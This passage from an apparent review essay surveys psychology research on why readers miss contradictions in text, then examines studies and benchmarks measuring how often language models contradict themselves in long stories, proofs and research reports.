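Paape and colleagues (2020) found in a German study that people with better working memory were no less prone to the mistake, which counts against the explanation that the negatives overload memory. Whether people made the mistake depended partly on how well the sensible message fitted their knowledge of the world. Another proposal is that "No X is too Y to Z" has become an idiom with its own fixed meaning, in which case readers are not making a mistake.

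Suppose the trial report contained a sentence of this kind, "No side effect was too minor to be left out", and a page later said "We recorded every side effect". Taken literally, the first sentence means that the researchers left out every side effect, so the two contradict each other. Hardly anyone would notice, because both seem to describe the same careful record-keeping. The oversight might do no harm here, since the writer probably meant what the reader understood. But the reader would have corrected the text without knowing it, and might do the same when the writer had made a real mistake.

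### Parts that make sense separately

The comparative illusion works differently, because a sentence like "More people have been to London than I have" has no coherent meaning to get wrong. The first half starts a comparison of how many people have gone, but the second half fits a comparison of how often. Leivada, Mitrofanova and Westergaard (2021), in *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse*, asked 276 Greek speakers to judge such sentences. Those who used only Greek rejected 39% of them, while those who also spoke a Germanic language and lived abroad rejected 56%. Both groups judged more than 80% of the ordinary control sentences correctly. The bilingual group also took longer over every kind of sentence, so extra care may explain part of the difference.

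Readers can miss a clash between two neighbouring words. *Shallow semantic processing of text* reports that readers, especially weaker ones, often failed to object to phrases such as "tranquillizing stimulants". Eye movements showed that those who did object had spent no longer than others on the phrase at first, but had spent longer looking back at it. Noticing even this kind of clash therefore seems to require rereading.

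The *text-change task* also tests how precisely readers represent a word. People read a short text twice in succession and say whether a word has changed, for example from "cider" to "beer". Sanford and Sturt (2002) treat missed changes as a sign that readers hold only a rough meaning for the word, perhaps no more than "a drink". *Depth of lexical-semantic processing and sentential load* (Sanford, Sanford and colleagues) reports that readers notice a change more often when the text puts narrow focus on the word. "Cider" has narrow focus if the text has just raised the question of what someone drank, but not if it has only asked what happened that evening. *Shallow processing and attention capture in written and spoken discourse* (Sanford, Sanford and colleagues) suggests that several other devices also draw attention to particular parts of a text.

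Readers who miss a change may never have worked out the precise meaning, or they may have forgotten it by the second reading. In either case, they are less likely to notice a change to a detail mentioned in passing than to one that answers a question raised in the text. Many of the figures and dates that have to agree in a report are mentioned in passing.

### When does checking stop?

Karimi and Ferreira (2016) combine these ideas in a model with two routes to meaning. One uses rules of thumb and general knowledge, and the other works through the grammar. Both routes run at the same time, but the first is usually quicker. Readers try to reach what Karimi and Ferreira call *cognitive equilibrium*, a state in which the text fits what they know and leaves little uncertainty. Once readers reach it, they put less effort into the grammatical route, even if it has not finished.

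The model predicts that readers will stop checking early when the quick meaning is sensible and continue when it is not. That fits the deer in the zoo, where an implausible misreading misled fewer people, and the passives, where the quick meaning, that a dog bit a man, is sensible. Slattery's and Qian's findings fit less well, because their readers seem to have worked out the grammar and still kept the wrong idea.

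Brain recordings have not settled whether the quick route comes first. Van Herten and colleagues (2005) had people read sentences in which, for example, a fox shot a poacher. The sentences produced the brain response usually linked to trouble with grammar, not the one linked to words whose meaning doesn't fit. The researchers concluded that readers had first understood that the poacher shot the fox and then found that this conflicted with the grammar. Acuña-Fariña notes that readers could also have analysed the grammar correctly first, then tried to revise their analysis because the event made no sense.

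*Noisy-channel* accounts offer another explanation. They start from the fact that speakers and writers make slips, so the words on the page may not be the words intended. A rational reader therefore weighs how likely each message is against how likely it is that someone with that message would produce these words:

P(message | words) ∝ P(message) × P(words | message)

Zhang, Ryskin and Gibson (2023) explain depth-charge sentences by proposing that readers who "misunderstand" them are inferring what the writer probably meant. Suppose that for every person who wants to say that all head injuries should be ignored, 1,000 want to say that head injuries need attention. Suppose also that one in 50 of those 1,000 produces Wason and Reich's sentence by mistake, while everyone who wants to say that all should be ignored uses it. The sensible meaning is then 20 times as likely as the literal one (1,000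 × 1/50 = 20).

Ferreira and Patson also expect listeners to repair slips such as "I left the briefcase in my cigar". But under good-enough processing, the error comes from limited work, while under noisy-channel accounts it comes from a judgement about what the writer probably meant.

Some results favour the noisy-channel account. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013) found that people were more likely to replace a literal meaning with a sensible one when doing so took fewer changes to the wording. People also made more of these repairs when the surrounding sentences contained obvious errors, and fewer when many of those sentences described implausible events. If readers simply stopped at the first sensible meaning, we would not expect the size of the slip to matter.

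Other results favour good-enough processing. The sentence about the maid and the princess contains no slip to repair, yet how deeply people read it depended on the questions they expected. In the text-change task, both versions can be sensible, so a preference for likely messages does not explain why readers miss the change. The two accounts are compatible, and readers may well both repair slips and read shallowly.

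### A prediction for long, polished text

Nearly all of these experiments used texts of one or two sentences, many of them designed to mislead, so their implications for a long report are predictions.

If the good-enough account is right, readers should check polished, predictable prose less than rough or surprising prose, because they quickly find a sensible meaning for each sentence and have little reason to keep working on it. They should check even less when the text is long. Ferreira and Patson argue that in conversation, once people have a good-enough interpretation of what they've heard, they stop working on it when new material arrives. Readers of a report can go back to an earlier sentence, but they need a reason to do so.

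Noisy-channel accounts partly predict the opposite. On these accounts, readers who see no mistakes in a text should assume the writer was careful and take odd wording more literally. But when the content is predictable, they should be quicker to replace an odd statement with the one they expected.

An experiment could test the good-enough account against noisy-channel accounts by planting the same contradiction in a clean report and in one with a dozen typing errors. If the errors disturb readers enough to keep them checking, as expected under the good-enough account, readers should miss the contradiction more often in the clean report. They should miss it more often in the report with errors if typing errors make them more forgiving, as expected under noisy-channel accounts.

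## Why do readers miss two statements in a text that conflict?

In experiments, readers miss many contradictions planted in a text, even when the two statements are next to each other and the experimenter has told people to look for contradictions. They miss them even though they can look back at the text, which one might expect to make contradictions easier to notice than the wrong name in the Moses question.

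### The illusion of knowing

In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) studied people who mistakenly believe they have understood a text. They counted an illusion whenever a reader missed a planted contradiction and still claimed to understand the text well.

In two preliminary studies, people read a 1,600-word introduction to size constancy, the reason a person walking away doesn't seem to shrink. A sentence near the end contradicted something the earlier text implied. In the first study, 92% of the 24 readers were fairly or very certain that they had understood that passage. In the second, the experimenters warned readers that some versions of the text were hard to understand, so that they wouldn't be embarrassed to admit confusion, and 95% were still confident. Interviews found no one who had noticed the contradiction and kept quiet, so the last of the four steps,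 reporting, was not the problem. The problem may have been the first step, because the earlier point was only implied and many readers may not have worked it out.

The main experiment removed that difficulty by putting the two conflicting statements in adjacent sentences at the end of the text. Each of 94 students read three short texts about the Black Death, currency devaluation, and politics in the media. Two of the texts contained a contradiction. The experimenters told the students to search for contradictions and explained two examples in a practice text. Students read at their own pace with the whole text in front of them. To get credit for finding a contradiction, they had to write down the numbers of the two sentences and explain the conflict. They then rated their understanding from 1 to 4.

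Half the students read only the final paragraph of each text, and the others read two introductory paragraphs first. Glenberg and colleagues also varied the wording. In the politics text, the second-to-last sentence describes swings in party loyalty and frequent changes in people's preferred candidate. The consistent version then ends with the claim that voters' confusion "may explain the erratic changes in the opinions of the electorate". One contradictory version replaces "the erratic changes" with "this stability". The other explains "these findings" by suggesting that confusion may keep people out of politics, "thus stabilizing political opinions".

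"This stability" presents the stability as *given* information, already established in the text, while "thus stabilizing" presents it as *new*. The table shows how often students missed each kind of contradiction, with 47 students in each row.

| Text length | Wording of the conflict | Missed it | Missed it and rated their understanding 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | Given | 5 (11%) | 3 (6.4%) |
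| One paragraph | New | 15 (32%) | 7 (14.9%) |
| Three paragraphs | Given | 17 (36%) | 11 (23.4%) |
| Three paragraphs | New | 29 (62%) | 24 (51.1%) |

Both the extra paragraphs and the "new" wording reliably increased the illusions. Confidence also poorly predicted who had found the contradiction. With three paragraphs, students gave a high rating in 76% of cases where they missed it and 83% of cases where they found it.

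Students who read three paragraphs were worse at telling consistent texts from inconsistent ones than students who read only one. If they had just been more reluctant to call anything a contradiction, they should have raised fewer false alarms, but they wrongly flagged one of the last two sentences in 19% of the consistent texts, compared with 15% for students who read one paragraph. Combining these figures with the average detection rates gives a d′ of about 1.8 for one paragraph and 0.9 for three.

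The illusions were spread across many students rather than concentrated in a few careless ones. If a few students had accounted for most of them, most students would have had either two illusions or none. In the three-paragraph group, 18 students had none, 23 had one and 6 had two, which is almost exactly what chance would produce if every student had the same risk of an illusion on each text.

The paper itself contains a contradiction. According to a summary at the end of its results, "marking the contradicting information as given increased the frequency of illusions". The figures show the opposite, as do the abstract and the discussion. The three psychologists apparently missed this error even though they were writing about missed contradictions, and the journal did not catch it either.

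### Given and new information

Glenberg and colleagues used an idea from Haviland and Clark (1974) to explain the effect of wording. A reader divides each sentence into a given part and a new part, looks earlier in the text for a match to the given part, and attaches the new part to that match.

"This stability" therefore makes the reader look back for some mention of stability. The previous sentence describes swings and changes, so the reader finds no match and notices the conflict. In the other version, "these findings" makes the reader look back for findings, and the polls match. The reader then adds the new claim, that opinions are stabilizing, without comparing it with anything. On this account, wording that presents a claim as new causes failures at the third step, comparison. Memory should not be the problem, since the conflicting sentence is directly above.

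This evidence has a weakness, because the "new" versions changed the wording and also gave a reason for the conflicting claim. The Black Death text first says that landlords were left with far fewer serfs. Its "new" ending says that more workers were available because the disease also killed many nobles, which broke the bond between serfs and lords and created a class of mobile workers. A reader could accept both statements by supposing that the freed workers outnumbered the missing serfs. Some of the students who "missed" the contradiction may have reasonably reconciled the two statements this way.

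Glenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the account also doesn't explain readers' confidence. They suggest that readers assume they understand until something goes wrong, such as an unfamiliar technical term or a failed match. This takes little effort and usually works. But if readers never compare two conflicting statements, nothing alerts them to the problem, and they feel the same as if the text were consistent. The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) likewise treats the feeling of comprehension as a fallible inference rather than a direct reading of what someone has understood.

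### Explaining the conflict away

Baker and Anderson (1981), in *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*, describe an earlier study in which Baker found that readers often repair a faulty text. College students read six passages, each with an inconsistent fact, an unclear reference or a connecting word that made no sense. The students expected to discuss the passages and did not know about the faults. When the experimenter later asked them to find the faults, they identified only 38%.

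Their accounts of how they had read the passages suggest that many had noticed something. Some had resolved the problem with an inference or decided it was too trivial to bother with. Others had given the text a meaning its author did not intend. These readers had compared the statements but never concluded that the text was wrong, so they failed between the third step and the fourth. However, they gave these accounts after learning that the passages were faulty, and may have invented some of the explanations on the spot.

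In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch (1992) found similar repairs without asking readers to explain themselves. People read short paragraphs containing contradictory statements and later recalled what they had read. Those who missed the contradiction often recalled only one statement, or neither. Others recalled both but explained the conflict away.

Otero and Kintsch simulated these results with Kintsch's *construction-integration model*, an influential theory of how people understand text. Richter and Singer, in *Discourse updating*, explain how it works. The reader takes in a text piece by piece, and each piece goes through these steps:

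1. *Construction.* The reader builds a network of ideas from the words. "The turtle ate lettuce" brings in the stated idea, a more general one (the turtle was feeding), links to the earlier text, and associations. Some associations are relevant, such as that turtles eat plants, and others are not, such as that they walk slowly.
2. *Integration.* Activation spreads through the network and builds up in the ideas with the most connections. The turtle's slow walk has few links to the rest, so it fades.
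3. *Carrying over.* The reader keeps a few of the most active ideas in working memory and moves on to the next piece of text.

Readers normally give important statements more weight than minor ones. In the simulation, readers who miss a contradiction take this too far. They believe too strongly in their overall interpretation of the text, or in what they thought before reading it.

A small network with invented numbers shows how too much weight can hide a contradiction. It has three items from the trial report: the topic of recruitment at Hull, the statement that all sites closed in March, and the later statement that Hull enrolled 40 patients in May. The topic and each statement support each other with a strength of 0.5, and the two statements weaken each other with a strength of 0.2. Every item starts with an activation of 1. In each round, what an item receives from the other two is added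 to or subtracted from its activation, and then all the values are rescaled so that the highest is 1.

When the values settle, both statements have an activation of 0.61, so the reader has both in mind and can compare them. If the reader instead takes the March closure as the main point and gives its link to the topic four times the weight, the closure settles at 0.97 and Hull's 40 patients at 0.15. The statement about Hull then drops out when the reader moves on, leaving a consistent account in which recruitment ended in March.

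Some readers recall only one of two conflicting statements. They may have understood both but not kept both in mind long enough to compare them. This evidence is indirect, because recall is tested after reading. A reader might have had both statements in mind while reading and forgotten one later.

### Readers slow down at conflicts

Other experiments seem to show that readers notice contradictions all the time. Albrecht and O'Brien (1993) had people read a story in which Mary orders a cheeseburger. Richter and Singer report that people read that sentence more slowly if the story had earlier described Mary as a vegetarian than if it had described her as a junk food fanatic. This is the *consistency effect* mentioned earlier. Readers also slow down at conflicts about place, as when an instructor comes into a health club and the story has left Jane waiting outside, and about time, as when Claudia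 is waiting for Markus on a railway platform although her train was due after his.

Baker and Anderson found the effect in factual prose. They had 90 students read history passages on a computer, one sentence at a time, and the students could go back to earlier sentences. One passage said all of a civilization's industries were in private hands and then, in the next sentence, that the government owned the textile industry. Another version misstated the main point, saying the economy was marked by poverty and then describing successful industries and flourishing farms. Students spent longer on the conflicting sentences and looked back at them more often.

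Psychologists call the process behind these delays *validation*, the reader's checking of new statements against earlier text and prior knowledge. *Validation in Reading Comprehension* describes it as immediate and routine, so readers don't have to decide to check. In the RI-Val model (resonance, integration and validation), a sentence first calls up related memories through resonance, which is passive. The reader then links those memories to the sentence and checks the links by matching their features. The reader moves on when the result seems good enough, a point called the *coherence threshold*, but the checking continues in the background, which is why people often slow down at the sentence after the conflict as well.

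Readers can slow down at a sentence without having found a contradiction. A vegetarian can order a cheeseburger for a friend, so Mary's order is surprising but not impossible. Rapp's *Revising what readers know* describes experiments in which people had trouble with the cheeseburger sentence even when the story had already qualified its description of Mary. They seem to have been reacting to the old description, although the full text no longer conflicted with her order.

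### Slowing down without noticing

Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit (2023), in *Text validation*, tested whether readers become aware of the conflicts that slow them down. In the first experiment, people read stories at their own pace and slowed down at conflicting sentences and the sentences that followed. In the second, people judged whether the critical sentences were consistent and overlooked almost half of the conflicts. In the third, the researchers turned the critical sentences into explicit questions, and people were about as accurate when the sentence conflicted with the story as when it agreed.

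The third experiment is the most informative. Readers can answer such a question correctly only if they understood the earlier statement and still remember it, so misunderstanding or forgetting is unlikely to explain the misses in the second experiment. But a question prompts people to search their memory, which reading a sentence may not do. Readers in the second experiment may therefore have failed to recall the earlier statement when they reached the conflicting one, or they may have recalled it but compared the two too loosely.

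Singer and colleagues favour a third possibility, that readers can register a conflict without becoming aware of it. They propose adding a quick, passive validation stage to the construction-integration model to account for this. The slowdown in their first experiment is consistent with the proposal but doesn't prove it, because it is an average. According to Frick and Schüler, other research has found only a weak link between how much people slow down at inconsistencies and whether they identify them. That counts against treating the delay as a sign of awareness.

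The *two-step model of validation* separates passive checking for conflicts from a slower, deliberate effort to resolve them. Readers make this effort only if they are motivated and have attention to spare.

Frick and Schüler's story about the card game and the chess game repeats the design of the second experiment. In their first version, 180 people judged every sentence in 20 stories, and they missed 44% of the conflicts in stories without pictures. A surprise test at the end asked what the men in the park had been playing. After stories of this kind, people chose the first statement (here, the card game) 66% of the time and the second (chess) 19%. They chose "both" only 12% of the time, so few had resolved the conflict by assuming the men played two games.

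Some people remembered the first statement and still accepted the second. People missed 44% of the conflicts and remembered the first version in 66% of cases, so in at least 10% of cases they missed the conflict despite remembering the first version. The true share could be much larger, but it can't be calculated from the averages.

The participants were also very reluctant to call a sentence inconsistent, and did so for only 5% of the critical sentences that fitted the story. Their d′ is about 1.8, much the same as for Glenberg's students with one paragraph, who missed only 21% of the contradictions. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that response bias explains a good part of the higher miss rate. Frick and Schüler also suspect response bias, partly because both of their practice stories were consistent.

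### Length and distance

Readers can miss more contradictions in a longer text even when the conflicting statements are no farther apart. In Glenberg's experiment, the two conflicting sentences were always next to each other, yet students missed 21% of the contradictions in one-paragraph texts and 49% in three-paragraph texts.

Glenberg and colleagues suggest that extra text gives readers more places to connect a new sentence, and that most of these connections don't reveal the conflict. A reader of the politics text might connect the last sentence to an earlier remark about confusing news coverage, where it fits well. The extra paragraphs also lengthen the search. The politics text grows from three sentences to ten, so the number of sentence pairs to compare rises from 3 to 45. Either explanation would make a long AI-written report harder to check than a short one, even if all its contradictions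 were between neighbouring sentences.

Distance should still make the second step harder, but reading times do not always show this. In the stories used in *Validating presupposed versus focused text information* (Singer, Solar and Spear, 2017), an early sentence mentions a truck or a bus, and later a character says or thinks something about the truck. Readers slowed down when the vehicles did not match, by similar amounts at different distances between the two mentions. Passive recall may therefore work across some distance, at least in a short story about a single vehicle. A total in a long report has many other figures around it, any of which could come to mind instead.

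### Presupposed wording

A speaker who *presupposes* something treats it as settled. Baker and Wagner (1987), in *Evaluating information for truthfulness*, give the example of a sentence that says it was the president who authorized use of "the debilitating chemical weapon". The sentence invites listeners to question who authorized the weapon, but not whether anyone used it or whether it was debilitating. Subordinate clauses also draw less scrutiny. In one experiment, students caught 81% of the false facts in subordinate clauses, compared with 89% in main clauses.

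This seems to contradict Glenberg's result. Presuppositions are a kind of given information, and people check them less carefully here, but Glenberg's students found more contradictions when the wording marked information as given.

The two results may be compatible because the tasks differed. Baker and Wagner's false facts conflicted only with general knowledge, so readers had no earlier statement to look for. "This stability" refers to a particular earlier statement, which readers have to find to make sense of the phrase. If this is right, wording that presents information as given hides a conflict with general knowledge but can help to expose a contradiction within the text.

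The truck stories do not support either effect, because readers slowed down equally whether the wording presented the truck as given or as new. But those experiments measured reading time, whereas Glenberg's measured what people reported. Wording might have little influence on passive checking and still affect whether a reader becomes aware of the conflict. Nobody can tell from these experiments whether this is so, because no group of readers did both tasks with the same texts.

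### Goals, warnings and working memory

If validation is passive, a reader's goals should have little effect on it. van Moort, Koornneef and colleagues (2022), in *Validation Processes and Reading Purpose*, tested this with 120 Dutch students and 40 short history texts. They told some students to memorize the texts for a test the next day and the others only to read attentively. One text described the Statue of Liberty's money troubles and said the project seemed doomed, then reported that France had delivered the statue. In other versions, the earlier sentences made the delivery seem likely, or the later sentence falsely denied it.

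Students preparing for the test read more slowly. They generally remembered the critical sentences better, but not when those sentences clashed with the earlier text. There was no evidence that they validated the text any differently. The clashes were mild, since a project can seem doomed and still succeed. A study goal might matter more with outright contradictions.

Other tasks do seem to affect how soon readers react. A conference poster by Allison Sonia describes an experiment by Williams and colleagues (2018), who asked three comprehension questions after each passage. With these questions, readers noticed odd statements immediately. In terms of the RI-Val model, the questions raised the coherence threshold, so readers waited for more of the checking to finish before moving on.

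Warnings have had mixed results. Baker and Anderson told half of their students to look for inconsistencies, but those students read no more slowly, looked back no more often and noticed no more conflicts than the others. Perhaps all the students were already reading carefully because they expected questions. In another of Baker's studies, the passage described Ronald Reagan as governor of Montana. The error was noticed by 24% of students asked to underline anything hard to understand, and by 51% of those who knew that some facts would be wrong. Most said afterwards that they knew he had been governor of California. But that is an external error, and a warning may help more with those because it reminds people to use what they already know.

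In *Validation*, van Moort, Koornneef and van den Broek (2018) found that readers' working memory capacity did not influence how they processed conflicts with the earlier text or with their own knowledge. Readers with less capacity might have slowed down less because they missed more conflicts, or slowed down more because they noticed conflicts but struggled to resolve them, but the study found neither pattern. This result again concerns passive checking in short texts. Someone who has to add up three enrolment figures while reading a report is checking more deliberately, and may depend much more on working memory.

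### Conflicts between text and pictures

Reports often include figures, and readers seem to miss more contradictions between figures and text than within the text. In Frick and Schüler's second experiment, some stories mentioned only "a game" while the picture showed men playing cards, and a later sentence referred to the chess game. People flagged 42% of these sentences, compared with 61% when the text also mentioned the card game. Some participants had wondered whether the pictures counted, so the third experiment began with a worked example of a conflict between a picture and a sentence. The rates rose to 56% and 68%.

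Even these figures probably overstate how often people noticed the conflict with the picture. When there was no picture and the text mentioned only "a game", people still called the chess sentence inconsistent about a quarter of the time, although nothing in the story contradicted it.

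## How do contradictions get into text written by models?

Researchers planted the contradictions in the reading experiments, but language models produce them without being asked. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure how often this happens in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*. They had four models write short encyclopedia-style descriptions. For each sentence, they then gave the same model the preceding text and asked it to state the same fact again. In one case, ChatGPT first wrote that the computer scientist William Freeman was born in 1955, then gave the year as 1960. The correct year is 1957. The two versions conflicted for 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences, the lowest rate of the four models, and 22.9% of Vicuna-13B's, the highest.

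A reader would see only one version, so these are not contradictions within a text. They suggest that the models often had no settled answer, so a text that mentions a fact twice could give two answers. But by the second mention, the first answer is already in the text, and the model could repeat it.

### One token at a time

A model computes each token from the text so far, so its input usually includes the earlier statement, but that statement may have little influence. A mechanism called *attention* gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes to the next prediction. Suppose a model is writing about slow recruitment at Hull, and the most recent words make "picked up in May" a likely continuation. The sentence that rules it out, "All sites closed in March", may be thousands of words back and doesn't mention Hull.

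Training only weakly discourages contradictions, because nearby words are enough to predict most tokens. A date that has to match one ten pages earlier is only a few tokens among thousands.

The order in which a model writes figures can also lead to contradictions. The trial report gives the total of 480 before the figures for the three sites. Once a model has written 480, 210 and 165, it has to subtract to find the only figure that fits for Hull, which is 105. A person who noticed that the figures didn't add up could go back and change the total, but a model writing in a single pass can only add tokens.

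Small risks of contradiction also add up. A long text might have 200 places where a new detail has to agree with an earlier one. If the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole text will be consistent only 13% of the time. At 99.9%, the figure is 82%.

Many recent models produce a long stretch of *reasoning* before they write the answer, in which they can list the characters and dates, do the sums, and correct a total. This should help most with facts that the model can settle in advance, and less with details that come up during the writing, such as the colour of a minor character's eyes. The model also produces its plan one token at a time, and still has to follow it thousands of words later.

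### Contradictions in long stories

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, tested models with 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, a collection they call ConStory-Bench. One prompt asks for a story about a pizza delivery in Alaska that runs into a moose. OpenAI's o4-mini then searched each story for passages that might conflict, compared them in pairs, and quoted both sides of every error it reported. The main measure is the density of errors:

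density = errors ÷ (words ÷ 10,000)

The researchers calculated this for each story and averaged the results for each model.

| System | Errors per 10,000 words | Average words per story | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |
| LongAlign-13B | 3.664 | 1,624 | 0.20 |

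The judge found about one error in every 11 stories by GPT-5, and one in every three by Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o made as few errors per story as GPT-5, but wrote only a seventh as much. *ConWriter* (2026) therefore recommends considering errors per 10,000 words together with length when a model writes much less than requested. Very short stories can also make a system look worse, because a single error in a 500-word story counts as 20 per 10,000 words. About nine in ten of LongAlign's stories were under 1,000 words.

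For nearly all the systems, most of the errors concerned either facts and details or timeline and plot. In one story, a man has blue eyes, and eleven paragraphs later he and his twin have "matching emerald eyes". A model that invents more has more of its own details to keep consistent. Most models had a higher error density when they invented a story from a minimal plot than when they continued an existing one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the densities were 0.67 and 0.39.

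These densities are probably too low. In a separate test with 1,000 planted errors, the judge found 55% of them, though this was far more than two professional writers did. About 88% of its reports were correct. If it did equally well on the real stories, the true densities would be about 1.6 times as high.

However, some of the reported errors are not contradictions. The categories include abandoned plots and shifts in tone, and one example, an iPhone in Victorian London, is an external error. Even some of the examples that Li and colleagues chose to illustrate the judge's work are doubtful. In one, the narrator has been hitchhiking since "a full decade before the millennium turned" and later says he has done it for about six years. The judge took the first statement to mean ten years of hitchhiking, but the narrator could be speaking in 1996. In another, an opera house is a ruin in one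 passage and full of life in a later one that reads like a flashback.

Models that reason before writing had a lower contradiction density in two of three comparisons. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had a density of 0.559, against 1.447 for the version without reasoning, and it wrote longer stories. For a smaller Qwen model, the densities were 0.959 with reasoning and 1.603 without. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had a higher density than V3, at 3.419 against 2.422, although both wrote very short stories. The paired models also differ in their training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

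*MUSE* (2026) applied the same measure to newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7), but it used only 38 prompts and a different judge, so its results aren't comparable with the table's. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the models under test. Even papers that use the same name for the measure can count differently. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), three mistakes of the same kind in one story count as one.

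### Length and position

The number of errors grew roughly in line with story length, with a correlation of 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2. This is expected if each new passage carries about the same risk of an error. If instead each pair of claims had the same small chance of conflicting, a story twice as long would have about four times as many errors.

*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) reports that when a judge reads a story of 50,000 or 100,000 words, the number of contradictions it lists grows far more slowly than the text, because it cannot list them all. If a judge also leaves out contradictions in 9,000-word stories, though to a lesser extent, errors could appear to grow in proportion to length when they actually grow faster.

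*When Stories Evolve* (2026) offers some evidence that the risk of contradiction rises as a story continues. The researchers followed simulated stories for up to 20 steps and recorded when each first contradicted itself. For a group of leading models, only 43.9% of these first contradictions came in the first ten steps. If the risk per step were constant, the share would be above half, because fewer stories would still be free of contradictions in the later steps. For a group of Qwen models, the share was 63.1%, which is consistent with a constant risk. A ten-step test would therefore have missed more than half of the first contradictions in the leading models' stories.

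Li and colleagues report that contradictions cluster between 40% and 60% of the way through a story. Most of the averages in their table are lower, between 34% and 49%. The average distance between two contradictory statements is often larger than the difference between their average positions, which suggests that the table lists some pairs in reverse, with the later statement as the original fact. Putting each pair in story order moves the average position of the second statement to between 40% and 51% for six of the seven kinds of error. The exception is confusion over who is narrating, where the two passages usually come early and close together.

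This does not make the middle of a story especially risky. If someone picked two points in a story at random, the later one would on average be two thirds of the way through. The second statement in a contradiction comes earlier than that on average, perhaps because stories introduce most of their facts near the beginning, or because the judge searched the later parts less thoroughly. Across the six kinds of contradiction, the average distance between the two statements ranged from 23% to 31% of the story, or about 2,100 to 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. A reviewer who compares only neighbouring paragraphs would miss many of these contradictions.

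### Uncertainty where errors occur

Li and colleagues also tested whether models are less certain when they make an error. They measured *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favours one:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of each candidate token. Two equally likely candidates give an entropy of 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. In stories by two Qwen models, passages with errors had an average entropy of 1.28 bits. The average over the whole text was 1.14 bits for the larger model and 1.07 for the smaller, so entropy in the passages with errors was 12% and 19% higher.

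The researchers conclude that the model "does not err unknowingly" and more often makes wrong choices when it is uncertain. The second claim is a fair reading of the averages, but the first goes too far. Suppose a model gives "blue" and "green" a probability of 50% each as the colour of a character's eyes. The entropy is 1 bit whether the story has never mentioned the colour, so that either word is fine, or said "blue" ten pages earlier, so that "green" would be a contradiction. Entropy measures how open the choice of word is, so high entropy need not be a sign of a conflict.

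Comparing contradictions with the whole text is also a problem, because much of any story consists of punctuation and common words that are easy to predict. Contradictions tend to involve names, numbers and descriptions, which are harder to predict even when they are right. A better test would compare wrong details with right ones of the same kind, such as eye colours or dates.

The difference was not large, either. In the passages with errors, the models gave their chosen tokens an average probability of 65%, compared with 69% and 71% over the whole text. Li and colleagues suggest that a program could stop and check the text whenever entropy passes a threshold. They do not report how many errors this would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. A model that fails to use the earlier statement might also give the wrong word a high probability, and this check would miss the error.

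### Steps that a model rejects when asked

A more direct way to find out whether a model can recognise an error is to show it the error and ask. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) did this in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. They asked models to write proofs for 300 problems in formal logic. Each step had to name the statements it followed from, and a program checked whether it followed from them. They also showed each step separately to the model that had written it and asked whether the conclusion followed.

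All nine leading models in this comparison wrote invalid steps that they rejected when they saw the step alone. Arkoudas and Batzoglou summarise the results in an index that runs from 0 to 1:

index = 1 − log(1 + 5x) ÷ log 6

Here x is the share of a model's proofs that contain at least one such step. Solving the formula for x gives about 20% for GPT-5.2, which had the best score, 0.62. The paper interprets that score as a chance of nearly 40% that a proof contains such a step, but the index is logarithmic. The formula also gives 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 31% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the lowest scores.

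The shares are higher among incorrect proofs. About 73% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's incorrect proofs and about 41% of GPT-5.2's contained a step that the same model rejected when it judged the step separately. So in many failed proofs, the model could recognise at least one of the errors.

A tendency to reject nearly everything probably doesn't explain how often GPT-5.2 rejected its own invalid steps. When it checked whole proofs in another of the tests, it wrongly faulted 12% of the sound ones. Those proofs averaged about 87 steps, so it must have accepted the great majority of sound steps. Random variation is harder to rule out, because a model may answer the same question differently on another try, and the index doesn't account for this.

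Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that models often can judge a single step but fail to use that ability during the larger task. When writing a proof, a model has to choose a useful step, keep track of the goal and get the notation right. When judging the step alone, it only has to decide whether the conclusion follows. The readers in Singer and colleagues' experiments similarly overlooked conflicts in a story but answered direct questions about the same facts correctly.

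An invalid step in a formal proof differs from a contradiction between two statements in ordinary prose, but the trial report poses a similar problem. A leading model will add 210, 165 and 125 correctly when asked, but the writing task includes no instruction to add them. The models tested were mostly ones that reason before they answer, so reasoning does not ensure that a model makes every check it can.

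Even a low error rate per step can spoil a long proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou estimate that GPT-5 made a logical error in about 4% of its proof lines, and GPT-5.2 in 0.9%. If every line had the same independent risk, a 50-line proof would contain no such errors 13% of the time for GPT-5 and 63% of the time for GPT-5.2.

### Research reports

Stories and proofs are convenient for testing, but people are more likely to act on a report. Ma and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score the consistency of reports from nine AI systems. A report with no contradictions got 100, one with one or two got 90, three or four got 80, and five or six got 70. The systems' average scores ranged from 76.2 to 92.4, with the commercial system Manus-1.6 scoring highest, which suggests that GPT-5.2 found roughly one to four contradictions per report.

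The lowest-scoring system was a version of the researchers' own TVIR-Agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same model scored 84.0 when it wrote reports through Anthropic's website with web search. By the same rough conversion, a score of 84.0 means a little under three contradictions per report, compared with four for the TVIR-Agent version.

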